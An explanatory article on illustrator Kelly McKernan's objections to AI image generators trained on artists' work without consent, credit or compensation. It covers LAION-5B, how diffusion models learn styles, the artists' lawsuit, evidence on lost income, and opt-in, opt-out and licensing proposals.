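# Kelly McKernan on consent, credit and compensation for artists in AI training

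## How McKernan's paintings and name came to be used in image generators

Kelly McKernan is a painter and illustrator in Nashville, Tennessee, who uses the pronoun "they" and works mainly in watercolour and acrylic. Their paintings tend to show women in bright greens, blues and pinks, surrounded by ornament that draws heavily on Art Nouveau, the decorative style of about 1900. McKernan calls this style "electric art nouveau", according to Ta's *Artist takes legal action alleging AI copies their creative style*, for the radio station KCRW. McKernan joined DeviantArt, an online gallery where artists post their work, in 2002, while still in high school. They finished a fine arts degree in 2009 and have been a full-time artist since 2012, according to the gallery Modern Eden, living on private commissions, gallery paintings, prints, and illustration for books and comics. Their work also includes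 book covers for self-publishing authors and album art for local musicians, according to *Kelly McKernan*, a TIME profile by Chow (2023).

Since 2022, McKernan has also been a public figure in a dispute about AI image generators, such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which make pictures from a written description called a prompt. Companies trained these systems on enormous numbers of captioned images from the internet, including some of McKernan's paintings. Users found that putting McKernan's name in a prompt produced pictures that looked rather like McKernan's. McKernan holds that the companies needed artists' consent and owed them credit and compensation. In January 2023, McKernan and the artists Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz sued several of the companies. Much of the dispute is about what happens to a painting after the artist posts it.

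### From a posted painting to a prompt

Many web pages attach a short caption to a picture, called alt-text, which screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors. On DeviantArt, these captions often consist of a title, the word "by" and a username. For example, one painting by Grzegorz Rutkowski, a Polish artist who later joined the lawsuit, has the caption "Underwater by 88grzes". McKernan's username, "kellymckernan", appears in the captions of some of their works, according to Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which sets out the artists' allegations. Anyone who collected those captions therefore also collected McKernan's name.

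LAION, a nonprofit organisation in Hamburg, Germany, collected 5.85 billion links to online images, with their captions, in a public index called LAION-5B, its best-known product. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built it. They began with Common Crawl, a public archive that saves around three billion web pages in each snapshot, and extracted the images that had alt-text. Their software downloaded these images and discarded tiny files and captions of fewer than five characters. It then used OpenAI's CLIP model to check whether each caption fitted its picture. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and an apt description get similar lists. The software dropped any English pair that scored below 0.28 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The filtering removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The procedure did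 not include asking the images' owners for permission.

LAION published a table in which each row has a link to a picture, a caption, the picture's dimensions, the similarity score and a few other scores, including one for how likely the picture is to bear a watermark. The table does not contain the pictures. Noveck and O'Brien (2023), in *‘I had rent due yesterday, and I’m $200 short’*, an Associated Press report, observe that LAION has largely escaped copyright challenges because it indexes images without storing them. That is a fair description of the dataset, though LAION did have to download the images once to score them. In an episode of the podcast Click Here that MIT CSAIL Alliances rebroadcast, the host mistakenly called LAION-5B a company in Sweden and described people using it to create pictures. LAION is German, and LAION-5B is a dataset, which cannot generate pictures.

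A company that wants to train on LAION-5B therefore has to download the pictures itself. LAION supplies a free tool that works down the list of links and saves a copy of each image. At this step, the company makes its own copy of a McKernan painting. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, including a selection of images that software had rated as attractive. They did this despite Schuhmann and colleagues' recommendation that the dataset be used only for academic research, and their advice against using it in finished products without careful checks. McKernan's lawyers allege that Midjourney used LAION's data as well.

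During training, the software adds random noise to a picture and gives the model the noisy picture along with its caption. The model estimates what the noise was. The software compares that estimate with the actual noise, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the next estimate is slightly better. After a vast number of repetitions, the model is good at turning noise into pictures and at using the words of a caption as clues. If a few dozen images with McKernan's name in the caption share bright colour, elaborate hair and dense ornament, the name becomes a useful clue that those features are present. The model's weights come to reflect that even if nobody at the company has heard of McKernan.

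When a user types McKernan's name in a prompt, a model like CLIP converts the prompt into numbers. The generator starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, using those numbers at each step to steer the image towards the sort of picture that was paired with those words in training.

In November 2023, McKernan's lawyers tested how adding the artist's name to a prompt changed the images. They gave Runway's image generator the prompt "chef", then "kelly mckernan chef". With the name added, the chefs turned into colourful feminine faces with elaborate hair and decorations. "Teacher" changed in the same way, and so did both words in Midjourney, where the lawyers had switched off the default style. One side in a lawsuit selected these examples, so they don't show how often adding the name has this effect. But only the name differed between the prompts, and it is hard to see what else could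 have caused the change.

Joseph Saveri Law Firm cites a 2023 experiment that better measures how often prompting with an artist's name works. Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for artwork from each of 70 named artists, then used a CLIP model to classify the images by artist. It was correct for 81% of them. CLIP is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so this was not a fully independent test, but 81% is far above chance with 70 names.

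The lawyers could not run the McKernan test on DreamStudio, the online service of Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion. After the suit began, entering the names of the three original plaintiffs there produced only an error message. The lawyers believe Stability AI blocked the names on purpose. If so, the block kept people from using McKernan's name on DreamStudio, but other companies' generators still responded to it.

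### What the model keeps

A finished model is a file of weights, a few gigabytes in size. It contains no image files and no record of which paintings shaped which output. McKernan's lawyers argue that it nevertheless contains compressed copies of its training data. A 2022 statement by Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive of Stability AI, supports their argument. He said the company had squeezed 100,000 gigabytes of images into "a two-gigabyte file that can recreate any of those".

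That cannot be literally true. Mostaque put the number of images at about two billion, so two gigabytes would leave about one byte per image, roughly the space a single letter of text takes up and too little to store a painting. The model mostly retains what large groups of images have in common, such as how fur looks, how oil paint catches light and what tends to go with a certain name. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, takes this view in *AI-generated images breach copyright law, artists say* (Woods and Ma, 2023), a report for NPR, the US public radio network. He describes models as learning patterns from images, brushstrokes and styles.

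But the averages don't hold for every image. Nicholas Carlini of Google and colleagues showed in 2023 that Stable Diffusion could return near-identical copies of some of its training images, and the lawyers rely heavily on this result. A model can evidently memorise particular pictures while retaining only general features of the rest. The lawyers also make the much broader claim that a model can reconstruct every image it trained on, which Carlini's experiments did not show.

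The evidence that the model memorised McKernan's paintings is thin. The text-prompt examples in the complaint show the artist's typical subjects and colouring, but the lawyers do not match them to particular paintings. They got closer resemblances by feeding a McKernan painting into the generator, either in place of a text prompt or alongside one. They argue that the generator could not have come so close without a stored copy. That inference seems hasty, because the software had just converted the painting into a numerical description and was using it to guide the output. Some resemblance was to be expected whether or not the model had memorised the painting.

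### Copyright, style and fair use

US copyright law treats a copied painting and a learned pattern differently. Copyright gives the creator of a specific work, such as one painting, the exclusive right to copy it, distribute it and make new works derived from it. It does not cover style, the manner that runs through many works. Quinn, in *Artists Against AI*, a post for a Loyola law review, quotes the statute, which denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Another painter may therefore work in McKernan's manner without infringing copyright, provided they do not reproduce a McKernan painting.

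The fair use doctrine allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Quoting a book in a review is the standard example. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it.

A company that downloads a whole painting has copied a work, so copyright plainly applies, and the dispute is over whether fair use excuses the copying. But the picture a stranger gets by typing McKernan's name usually resembles McKernan's style rather than a particular painting, which makes it much harder to challenge under copyright law. This is awkward for McKernan because the strangers' pictures were the ones they saw first and found upsetting.

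### How McKernan found out

McKernan learned about the image generators' outputs before learning about their training data. Midjourney launched a beta version in July 2022, and Creative Bloq's *Illustrator Kelly McKernan reveals the raw impact of AI on artists' lives* reports that from the beginning the company recommended using the names of living and dead artists. Kyle Chayka's New Yorker article *Is A.I. Art Stealing from Artists?* (2023) reports that a list recommending McKernan's name as a prompt appeared online in August 2022.

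McKernan's lawyers cite two later lists that include the artist's name. One is a spreadsheet in which Midjourney users track thousands of artists whom the generator can imitate, and the other is a catalogue of how Stable Diffusion responds to more than 1,700 names. A prompt on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, describes a gothic witch queen on a throne of skulls "by gerald brom by anna steinbauer by kelly mckernan by edward gorey". Its writer probably wanted to mix McKernan's style with others rather than get a substitute for a McKernan painting.

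People began tagging McKernan on Twitter and Instagram in pictures that McKernan had not made. McKernan had been curious about image generators at first, according to Woods and Ma, but the curiosity did not last. McKernan told Chow that the pictures resembled unfinished sketches still in McKernan's head. McKernan replied to people who tagged them, saying they had not consented to this use of their name or work. They also wrote to some of the companies but got no answer, they told Noveck and O'Brien. McKernan told Ta that people were also offering some of the pictures for sale on print-on-demand sites such as Redbubble, with McKernan's name in the metadata.

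Reports differ slightly on how often people used McKernan's name. Chayka reports more than 12,000 uses in prompts on Midjourney. Woods and Ma also give 12,000 but do not name a generator, and Quinn, who relies on NPR, changes the 12,000 uses to 12,000 images. Chow reports evidence of more than 11,000 images on Midjourney's server on Discord, the chat service through which people used the generator. A single prompt normally yields several images, so 12,000 prompts should have produced many more than 11,000. Some of these writers are probably counting the same thing under different names. The order of magnitude seems right for Midjourney, and the total across all image generators must be higher, since anyone could download Stable Diffusion and use it without posting the results. McKernan's name was still far from the most popular. The lawyers cite one estimate of over 400,000 uses for Rutkowski's.

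McKernan's accounts also differ on how many of their paintings went into the training data. They told Ta that companies had scraped over 50 of their works. On Click Here they said more than 50% of their paintings, then later in the same episode spoke of "these 50 or so paintings". Both could be true only if McKernan had made fewer than about a hundred paintings, which seems unlikely for someone who had been posting art for twenty years. "Over 50 works" is the safer figure, though it may well be too low, because the websites that let artists search LAION's data do not find every image.

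In 2022 DeviantArt released DreamUp, a subscription image generator that ran on Stable Diffusion. CBS News' *Artists sue AI company for billions* cites an independent analysis that traced at least 35,000 of Stable Diffusion's training images to DeviantArt. According to Woods and Ma, McKernan had been giving the site paintings for free for two decades and was livid.

In December 2022 McKernan wrote a viral post about what image generators were doing to their work and career. Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco concept artist who has worked on films including *Doctor Strange*, saw the post. Ortiz was gathering artists for a possible class action and asked whether McKernan was interested. McKernan recalled on Click Here that they answered "absolutely".

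## What McKernan objects to under consent, credit and compensation

McKernan objects to companies building image generators with billions of pictures whose makers had not agreed to it, taken from a dataset meant for nonprofit use. They do not object to AI itself, and told Creative Bloq that it had a lot of potential to make people's lives easier and their work more efficient. Their position would allow for an image generator whose makers asked artists first, credited them and paid them. This seems milder than what most professional artists think. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports a survey of 378 artists in which 99% disliked generative AI and 92% strongly disliked it. The researchers found some respondents by asking trusted artists to share the survey, which may have attracted people with strong feelings.

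### Where the phrase came from

Matthew Butterick, one of the lawyers who brought the suit, summed up the artists' objections in February 2023 as "the three 'C's": they had not consented to having their work in LAION-5B, had received no compensation, and got no credit in the generated pictures. McKernan did not coin the phrase "consent, credit and compensation".

The phrase is older than the suit. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, credit it to Monica Boța-Moisin, who used it in 2017 for the protection of Indigenous people's cultural property. The newsletter writer sixpeas contacted Boța-Moisin for *Giving credit for "consent, credit, and compensation" where it's due*. She replied that she had first presented her "3Cs' Rule" in a TEDx talk in Munich in December 2017, about five years before Butterick used the phrase, and that the talk went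 on YouTube two months later. This is her own account, but anyone can check the date and place. It is unknown whether Butterick got the phrase from her. The three words are ordinary, and two people could easily have combined them independently. sixpeas also found dozens of articles using the phrase, very few of which credited Boța-Moisin.

Boța-Moisin's rule applies to things like a village's traditional textile patterns. A company that wants to use a pattern signs a contract with the community. Ashoka's *Monica Bota-Moisin* (2024), a profile by an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs, explains the terms. Consent means the community agrees freely, in advance and with full information. Credit means the company acknowledges the community as its source, and compensation can be money or something else. Boța-Moisin designed the rule for traditions that intellectual property law often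 fails to protect, because no individual owns them and many communities never wrote them down. The rule is relevant to McKernan's case because copyright does not protect an artist's style either. But it depends on companies choosing to follow it, which the companies McKernan is suing did not do.

### Consent

Nobody asked McKernan before training on their paintings. Some companies and websites now let artists opt out, but McKernan pointed out to Creative Bloq that many artists do not know their work is in a dataset, and so cannot object. This seems right, since McKernan found out only because strangers tagged them in generated pictures, after the companies had finished training. Opting out then might keep a painting out of the next model, but it would not undo the current model's training on it. This is why McKernan thinks the rule should have been opt-in.

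Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers, and almost all of them wanted companies to ask before training on their work. Asking once may not be enough. One programmer was fairly comfortable with companies using his code because the tools were still weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job. By that reasoning, an artist who agreed to training in 2022 has not agreed to training for the far stronger models of 2026. Several employees doubted that they could refuse at all, since their employer owned what they made, but McKernan has more freedom to refuse as a freelancer.

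For some artists, enough money might make up for not being asked, but a company that pays afterwards for work the artist would have refused to sell has still overridden that refusal. Kyi's interviewees distinguished between work they did for an employer, which many were willing to see used, and personal projects, which some did not want a company to profit from at all. McKernan's paintings seem closer to the personal kind. On the Click Here episode that MIT CSAIL Alliances rebroadcast, McKernan said that most of them are self-portraits, "even if they're not my face".

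### Credit

Generated pictures do not name the artists whose work shaped them. This matters to illustrators because clients often find them through pictures that carry their names. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which creative workers were willing to accept less pay in return for attribution.

McKernan also objected to having their name attached to pictures they hadn't made. They said on Click Here that the top Google result for their artwork was at one point an image from Midjourney. A client looking for McKernan's work could therefore have judged them by someone else's picture. McKernan complained that their name had been "taken out of my own control".

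Missing credit and false association are separate harms, and fixing one can make the other worse. If Midjourney labelled every such picture "in the style of Kelly McKernan", McKernan would get credit, but their name would appear on even more pictures they did not make, and search engines would probably pick up the label. Some of Kyi's interviewees did not want credit for similar reasons. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work.

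A company could avoid the conflict by publishing the names of the artists whose work it trained on and keeping those names off the generated images. That would acknowledge McKernan without suggesting that they had made or approved the images. But it would give them little credit, as one name in a list of perhaps millions.

### Compensation

"These companies are profiting wildly off our unpaid labor," McKernan told Chow. They told Ta that print sellers were making money from McKernan's name and 15 years of McKernan's art while the artist struggled to pay rent. McKernan also says they are losing clients to the generators.

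Unpaid training and lost commissions are different grievances, though artists often run them together. If a company trained on McKernan's paintings and McKernan lost no clients, they could still say the company owed them for the paintings. McKernan could also lose clients to a generator trained only on licensed pictures, whose maker would owe them nothing for training. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a market in which creators compete with an AI to argue that paying for training could even make the loss of work worse. This could happen if payment persuades more artists to contribute, which would improve the generator and give buyers less reason to hire an artist.

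McKernan said on Click Here that they usually earned about $32,000 a year but only about $22,000 in 2023, a fall of 31%. They took a second job teaching illustration. A single book cover could pay McKernan's rent, but they said in early 2023 that such jobs were already disappearing.

McKernan told Creative Bloq that they could not say for certain how much of this was due to AI, but felt that at least some of it was. The caution is sensible, because freelance income goes up and down anyway. Before joining the suit, McKernan had also stopped painting for a while because there seemed to be no point. AI would be part of the reason for that too, but by discouraging McKernan rather than by taking their clients. Users typed McKernan's name into Midjourney prompts thousands of times, while McKernan had been doing several jobs a month, and most of those users would never have hired anyone. The host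 of Click Here was therefore wrong to describe each picture a stranger made with McKernan's name as one less illustration needed from McKernan.

### Whether illustrators are losing work

One artist's accounts cannot settle what caused the fall. The most relevant larger study is probably *Who Is AI Replacing?*, published in Management Science, which covers 1.4 million job posts on a large freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023, according to the technology site The Decoder. It estimates that the arrival of image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17%. It also found that posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes another study of a freelance platform, which found double-digit declines in graphic design and 3D modelling.

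The dates fit McKernan's story well. Very roughly, if McKernan's income had fallen by the same 17%, they would have lost about $5,400, about half their actual loss. But the study counts job posts rather than pay, and a painter who works for local musicians and self-publishing authors may have little in common with the average freelancer on a platform. The study also doesn't show that the companies' use of artists' work without permission caused the decline. Equally good generators trained on fully licensed data would presumably have had much the same effect.

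*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) looks more directly at illustrators, on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. In October 2022, the subscription service NovelAI launched an image generator that was very good at this kind of art. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were, because the generator struggled to draw the same character consistently from panel to panel. The researchers therefore compared illustrators with comic artists to account for other changes on the site. Illustrators who did not use AI posted 10.1% less than they otherwise would have, and those with links to commercial pages posted 14.3% less. Viewers also bookmarked their pictures less often. The declines were larger for illustrators whose subjects, such as Pokémon, were more popular with AI users, which suggests that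 competition was part of the cause. Bookmarks and uploads are not commissions, but artists on Pixiv rely on attention to sell subscriptions.

Newer figures from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, show a modest change in the same direction. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that art and illustration made up 1.10% of job posts in the first half of 2026, down 0.14 percentage points, or about a tenth, in a year. Video and animation gained 1.38 points over the same period. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers can coexist. A falling share also does not necessarily mean fewer jobs.

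The main evidence on the other side comes from Christos Makridis, who studied US wage and employment data for 2017 to 2024, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026). In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis reports no clear fall in earnings in the artistic occupations most exposed to AI, and uncertain effects on employment. But Makridis measured exposure to language models. An occupation can score low on that measure and still face a lot of competition from image generators, so the result is weak evidence about illustrators.

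Surveys suggest that the losses are uneven. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports on a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, in which about 12% of creative professionals said AI had reduced their income over the past year and 2.7% said they had lost more than half of it. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports a figure of 22% from a 2026 Nikkei survey of about 300 illustrators and other visual creators. Respondents, like McKernan, had to judge for themselves what had caused the drop. McKernan quite likely lost some work to AI, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole $10,000 to it.

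### Objections to McKernan's argument

A serious objection to McKernan's position is that human artists also learn from other people's work without asking permission. McKernan's own style draws heavily on Art Nouveau. If it is fine for a person to look at a picture and learn from it, the same may be true for a company's software. In that case, the companies needed no consent and probably owe no payment either.

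McKernan told Creative Bloq that a machine and a human are "very different", which is true but needs a reason. Click Here offers scale as the reason. A person who spends years studying McKernan's paintings becomes one more illustrator, who can finish only so many covers a month, while an image generator lets millions of people produce an imitation in seconds. Artists could live with imitation when it was slow, and it is reasonable to think that different rules should apply when it takes almost no effort. However, this argument is mainly about the damage imitation does, so it is a better case for payment than for a right to refuse. A more useful argument for consent is that the companies downloaded whole paintings and used the copies to build a product, which is more than looking at them.

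A second objection, which applies mainly to consent, is that McKernan put the paintings on public websites, where anyone could take them. But people post things for particular purposes, and making work public doesn't make it free to take. McKernan joined DeviantArt as a teenager to make friends with other artists, and nobody in 2002 could have meant to agree to the training of image generators.

The behavior of artists on DeviantArt also gives some evidence of what they thought they were agreeing to. When the site launched its DreamUp generator in November 2022, members' works entered training data by default. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin compared digital artists there with craft artists, whose work is less exposed to AI. The digital artists, none of whom used AI, published 21% fewer works after the change. Among those who also had Instagram accounts, the drop was 24% on DeviantArt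 but only 6% on Instagram, which could be chance. They seem to have kept showing their work, but less often on the site that had opted them in. They may also have disliked seeing generated pictures there, and the study cannot fully separate the two reasons.

The objection is stronger for paintings that McKernan posts now, knowing what may happen to them. But an illustrator who stays offline will struggle to find clients, so posting is not much of a free choice.

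Kate Downing, an intellectual-property lawyer, raised a different problem in an essay on the suit. Any one training image contributes so little to a generated picture that the picture is hard to call a derivative of it. "Mathematically speaking, the work comes from everything," she said. Her point was legal, but it also matters for payment. If companies set aside $1 billion and divided it equally among the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B, McKernan's 50 or so paintings would earn less than $9.

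That is a good reason to doubt that a flat fee per image would ever make up for the income from a lost book cover. It is less convincing when a user types McKernan's name, because McKernan's paintings then matter far more than the average image. A payment for each use of the name would reflect this. Artists can also reply as a group that, although each of them contributes almost nothing, there would be no generator to sell without all their pictures. The size of the contribution also has no bearing on consent. If someone took a penny from everyone in the country without asking, each person could still object to not being asked.

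McKernan sometimes reads discussions among AI users on Reddit and Discord, and often sees them accuse career artists of gatekeeping by keeping their skills to themselves and stopping other people from making the art they want. The accusation has some merit. Image generators let people who can neither paint nor afford a painter have the picture they imagined. Buyers benefit too. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports that AI-generated images increased sales on a popular image marketplace while squeezing out human creators. If companies had to get permission for every picture, their generators might well be worse or more expensive.

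McKernan wants companies to ask for the art they use and pay for it, as they pay for electricity and computer chips. McKernan is not trying to stop anyone from painting, or even from using AI. The benefit to users is a reason to want image generators to exist, but it doesn't explain why artists should supply the training data for free. It also doesn't justify print sellers using McKernan's name, since they could make and sell their pictures without it.

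Other defenders of AI art call image generators just another tool, like Photoshop. McKernan disagreed, telling Creative Bloq that AI is "a plagiarism slot machine". McKernan argued that users can't know how a generator weighs the words in a prompt, whether a good result is due to them or the algorithm, or whether they could repeat it.

This memorable line is one of McKernan's weaker arguments. Plenty of tools are unpredictable, including watercolour, which McKernan uses. Image generators are also more controllable than the comparison suggests. Stable Diffusion will generally produce the same picture again from the same prompt, settings and starting noise, and many programs let users give some words in a prompt more weight than others. "Plagiarism" is also too broad. It fairly describes generating an imitation of McKernan's work and selling it as one's own, but most generated pictures do not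 closely copy anyone's painting. In any case, McKernan does not need to show that AI isn't a tool, because people can use tools such as photocopiers to copy things they have no right to copy.

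## Opt-in licensing, regulation and the wider artists' campaign

McKernan wants opt-in to be the default. They also told Creative Bloq they hoped artists would be able to license their work to AI companies, with proper pay and credit. In May 2024, after attending a hearing in the lawsuit, McKernan posted on X that the artists demanded "accountability, artist protections, and regulation", according to Good Good Good's *Artist lawsuit against AI reaches milestone*. McKernan also spoke at Chicago Humanities' *The Verge AI Sessions*, a public panel on what guardrails artists need.

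These aims are general, and McKernan did not attach a price, a regulator or a particular law to them, or explain what should happen to generators that companies have already trained. In the Click Here episode that MIT CSAIL Alliances rebroadcast, the host described the artists as hoping to make companies stop training on their art, or at least pay when they do. Those outcomes differ because payment alone would not let an artist refuse. A painter can reasonably leave the drafting of laws to others, but the details determine whether artists get the right to refuse, payment, both or neither.

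McKernan guessed that it could take five to ten years to regulate AI properly. "I don't think I can wait that long," they told Creative Bloq.

### One artist under each rule

Suppose an artist has 50 paintings online. Most are on the artist's website and DeviantArt, and a few are on blogs that reposted them without permission.

Under opt-in, a company that wants the paintings has to find out who made them and ask their permission. The artist doesn't have to do anything until the request arrives, and can then agree, refuse or hold out for more money. If the company can't find the artist or gets no reply, it has to leave the paintings out.

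Under opt-out, the company can train on the paintings unless the artist objects. The artist has to learn that the dataset exists, work out which of the 50 paintings are in it, and object in whatever way each company accepts. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), written by a panel of copyright specialists, describes the practical difficulties. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site web crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should skip. Only the site's owner can edit it, so the artist can protect their own website, must rely on DeviantArt to protect its pages, and can do nothing about the blogs. Crawlers can also ignore the file. An artist could attach a notice to each image instead, but the notice may be lost when someone copies the image to another site. Blocking some search engines' crawlers may also remove the artist from search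 results, a serious problem for someone whose clients find them online.

The artist would also have to keep opting out. Ortiz (2023) argued in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, her evidence to a US Senate subcommittee, that companies constantly release and update models and that artists constantly publish new work. She added that opting out is especially hard for people who have little time, do not know the language or are not online.

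Neither rule does much about models that companies have already trained. Ortiz testified in 2023 that it was practically impossible to remove the influence of particular images from a large model without destroying it and starting again, which US regulators have occasionally forced companies to do. The techniques may have improved since, but nobody can recall the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded. A new opt-in law would therefore protect an artist's new paintings much better than those already used for training, unless it also made companies retrain their models or pay for past use.

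Opt-in is clearly better for this artist, but the artist still cannot tell a company that breaks the rule from one that has no interest in the paintings, because neither sends a request. Artists would need some way to see what companies had trained on, whether the rule was opt-in or opt-out.

### What a licence might pay

The simplest way to pay artists is to divide a fund equally among the images used. If a $1 billion fund covered every image in LAION-5B, an artist with 50 paintings in the dataset would receive less than $9. McKernan's income fell by $10,000 in 2023. To replace that one-year loss, the fund would have to pay $200 for each of the 50 paintings, and paying the same rate for every image would take more than $1 trillion.

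Equal sharing is flawed because it pays people by the number of images they contribute, while relatively few people bear most of the lost commissions. A snapshot of a car park would earn as much as a painting by an artist whose style thousands of users request by name.

Paying for each use of a name would direct more of the money to those artists. At an invented rate of 10 cents a prompt, the 12,000 reported uses of McKernan's name on Midjourney would have earned $1,200, and the 400,000 estimated for Rutkowski would have earned $40,000. McKernan's $1,200 is much more than $9 but still far below what they say they lost. The payments would also be easy to avoid, because a company could block the names, as Stability AI seems to have done with the plaintiffs', and users could describe an artist's style without naming the artist.

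*Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025) argues for another option, collective licensing, in which an organisation negotiates for many artists at once and shares out the money, much as similar organisations do for musicians. This would suit freelancers, who have little power to bargain alone. Tech Policy Press' *A New Contract for Artists in the Age of Generative AI* points out that small independent artists, unlike screenwriters and actors, cannot strike over AI. Collective licensing would be compatible with opt-in if artists chose whether to join.

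A compulsory licence would not meet McKernan's demand for consent. The law would let companies use any work for a set fee, so artists would be paid but could not refuse. A levy on AI companies could be even further from what McKernan wants, depending on who receives the money. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, supports a levy that would pay into a general fund for open information and give individual creators no right to payment.

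### Whether companies could ask everyone

Developers reply, with good reason, that getting individual permission is impractical at this scale. If finding and asking each image's owner took one minute, five billion images would take one person more than 40,000 years of full-time work. Many of the owners would be impossible to find.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends opt-out on the grounds that it lets companies train without a licence for every item, while owners who care can still object. He acknowledges a trade-off, in which easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for the people who own it. He also argues that copyright would continue to protect creators against what a trained system generates. That would be some help to an artist whose painting is reproduced nearly whole, but very little to McKernan, whose main complaint is about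 pictures that imitate their style.

Some companies have trained on licensed work. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, founded the music-generation company Jukedeck in 2012, and said on Click Here that it licensed all the music it trained on. This took time and money, and a music start-up presumably needed far less data than Stable Diffusion. Adobe's image generator, Firefly, is a closer comparison to Stable Diffusion. Adobe said it had trained Firefly on its stock library, openly licensed content and pictures whose copyright had expired. A stock library makes it easier to license work at scale because its owner already has contracts with the contributors.

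However, Ortiz told the Senate that Adobe's contributors could neither opt in to training nor opt out. She also complained that Adobe would not disclose everything in the training data. Firefly is therefore good evidence that a company can build an image generator without scraping the whole web, but weaker evidence that it can do so with the kind of consent McKernan wants. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, criticises consumer contracts that let companies train on what people post. It proposes that US states use consumer protection law to require opt-in consent for such training.

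The developers' argument is a good reason not to require permission for every picture on the internet, but it doesn't justify failing to ask a working illustrator who has a website and an email address. Companies could leave out anyone who did not answer. If a single artist's paintings contribute almost nothing to a generator, leaving them out should barely affect it, though that would not hold if most artists refused.

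### The campaign beyond McKernan

McKernan is best known in the artists' campaign for the lawsuit. Ortiz, a fellow plaintiff, has made more detailed demands. She testified in July 2023 to the Senate's subcommittee on intellectual property and, like McKernan, said she did not oppose AI itself. She called explicit opt-in "the only way forward" and asked Congress for several changes to the law.

Ortiz wanted Congress to reaffirm that only human authors can hold copyright, which would make generated pictures less attractive to businesses that need to own their artwork. She also wanted Congress to let existing agencies regulate training data by making companies disclose it and limiting what they may use. The agencies would close what she called "research to commercial" loopholes, which let a company build a product on data that a nonprofit collected, such as LAION-5B. Ortiz wanted artists and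 experts who had never worked for AI companies to have a say in the rules, to stop the industry from capturing its regulators.

She also asked for a right to sue in federal court, and to seek statutory damages, when a company trains on someone's data without consent. Statutory damages are amounts set by law, which a person can receive without proving exactly how much they lost. This would be very useful to McKernan, who cannot say how much of their fall in income was due to AI. Ortiz suggested that Congress could also create a federal right of publicity, which would give people control over commercial uses of their identity. Depending on how Congress wrote it, this right might help with prompts that use an artist's name, which copyright law covers poorly.

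Ortiz overstated the limits of generative models when she testified that one "cannot create anything it has not already seen in its training data". Generators routinely combine things that never appeared together in training, such as a chef and McKernan's style. Ortiz's case for disclosure and opt-in doesn't depend on the overstatement.

Newton-Rex later ran the audio team at Stability AI, one of the companies McKernan is suing. He resigned in 2023 because he disagreed with the industry's view that training on copyrighted work without consent was fair use. In October 2024 he published a one-sentence statement that called unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and said it "must not be permitted". *25K+ Artists Decry "Unlicensed Use of Creative Works" to Train AI* (Farfan, 2024) reports that more than 25,000 people had signed within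 days. Signatories included the painters Amoako Boafo and Cecilia Vicuña and the musicians Björn Ulvaeus and Thom Yorke. Anyone could sign, so the total does not measure what share of artists agree. The statement also leaves out questions that might have divided its signatories, such as how much a licence should cost and who should collect the money.

In early 2024 Newton-Rex started Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI models whose makers get creators' consent for the training data. He compared it to fair trade certification for coffee. The scheme needs no new law or court victory, but it works only if customers care about certification. An author who uses a generator because a human illustrator costs too much may not pay extra for a certified generator.

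Other artists have tried to make their pictures harder to train on. Ortiz worked with researchers at the University of Chicago on Glaze, a program that alters an image slightly to hinder imitation of the artist's style. A related program, Nightshade, makes changes that people can't see but that mislead a model trained on the image. McKernan said on the Click Here episode that they were excited to be among the first users of Nightshade, which its developers were adding to a painting McKernan had just finished. Researchers have since found ways to remove or get around such alterations, so artists can't count on them for lasting protection. The alterations also don't protect paintings that companies downloaded before the changes were made.

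### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Under Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, companies may copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner opts out by expressly reserving their rights. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act also requires the makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for recognising opt-outs. Senftleben (2025) explains in *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration* that this applies even to companies that train elsewhere, because the EU bars systems from its market if their makers ignored opt-outs. An American artist could therefore benefit, at least in principle.

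Creative Commons told the European Commission in October 2026 that there was still no agreed standard for opting out, and that companies did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry might let the artist with 50 paintings object once instead of company by company, but the artist would still have to know it existed.

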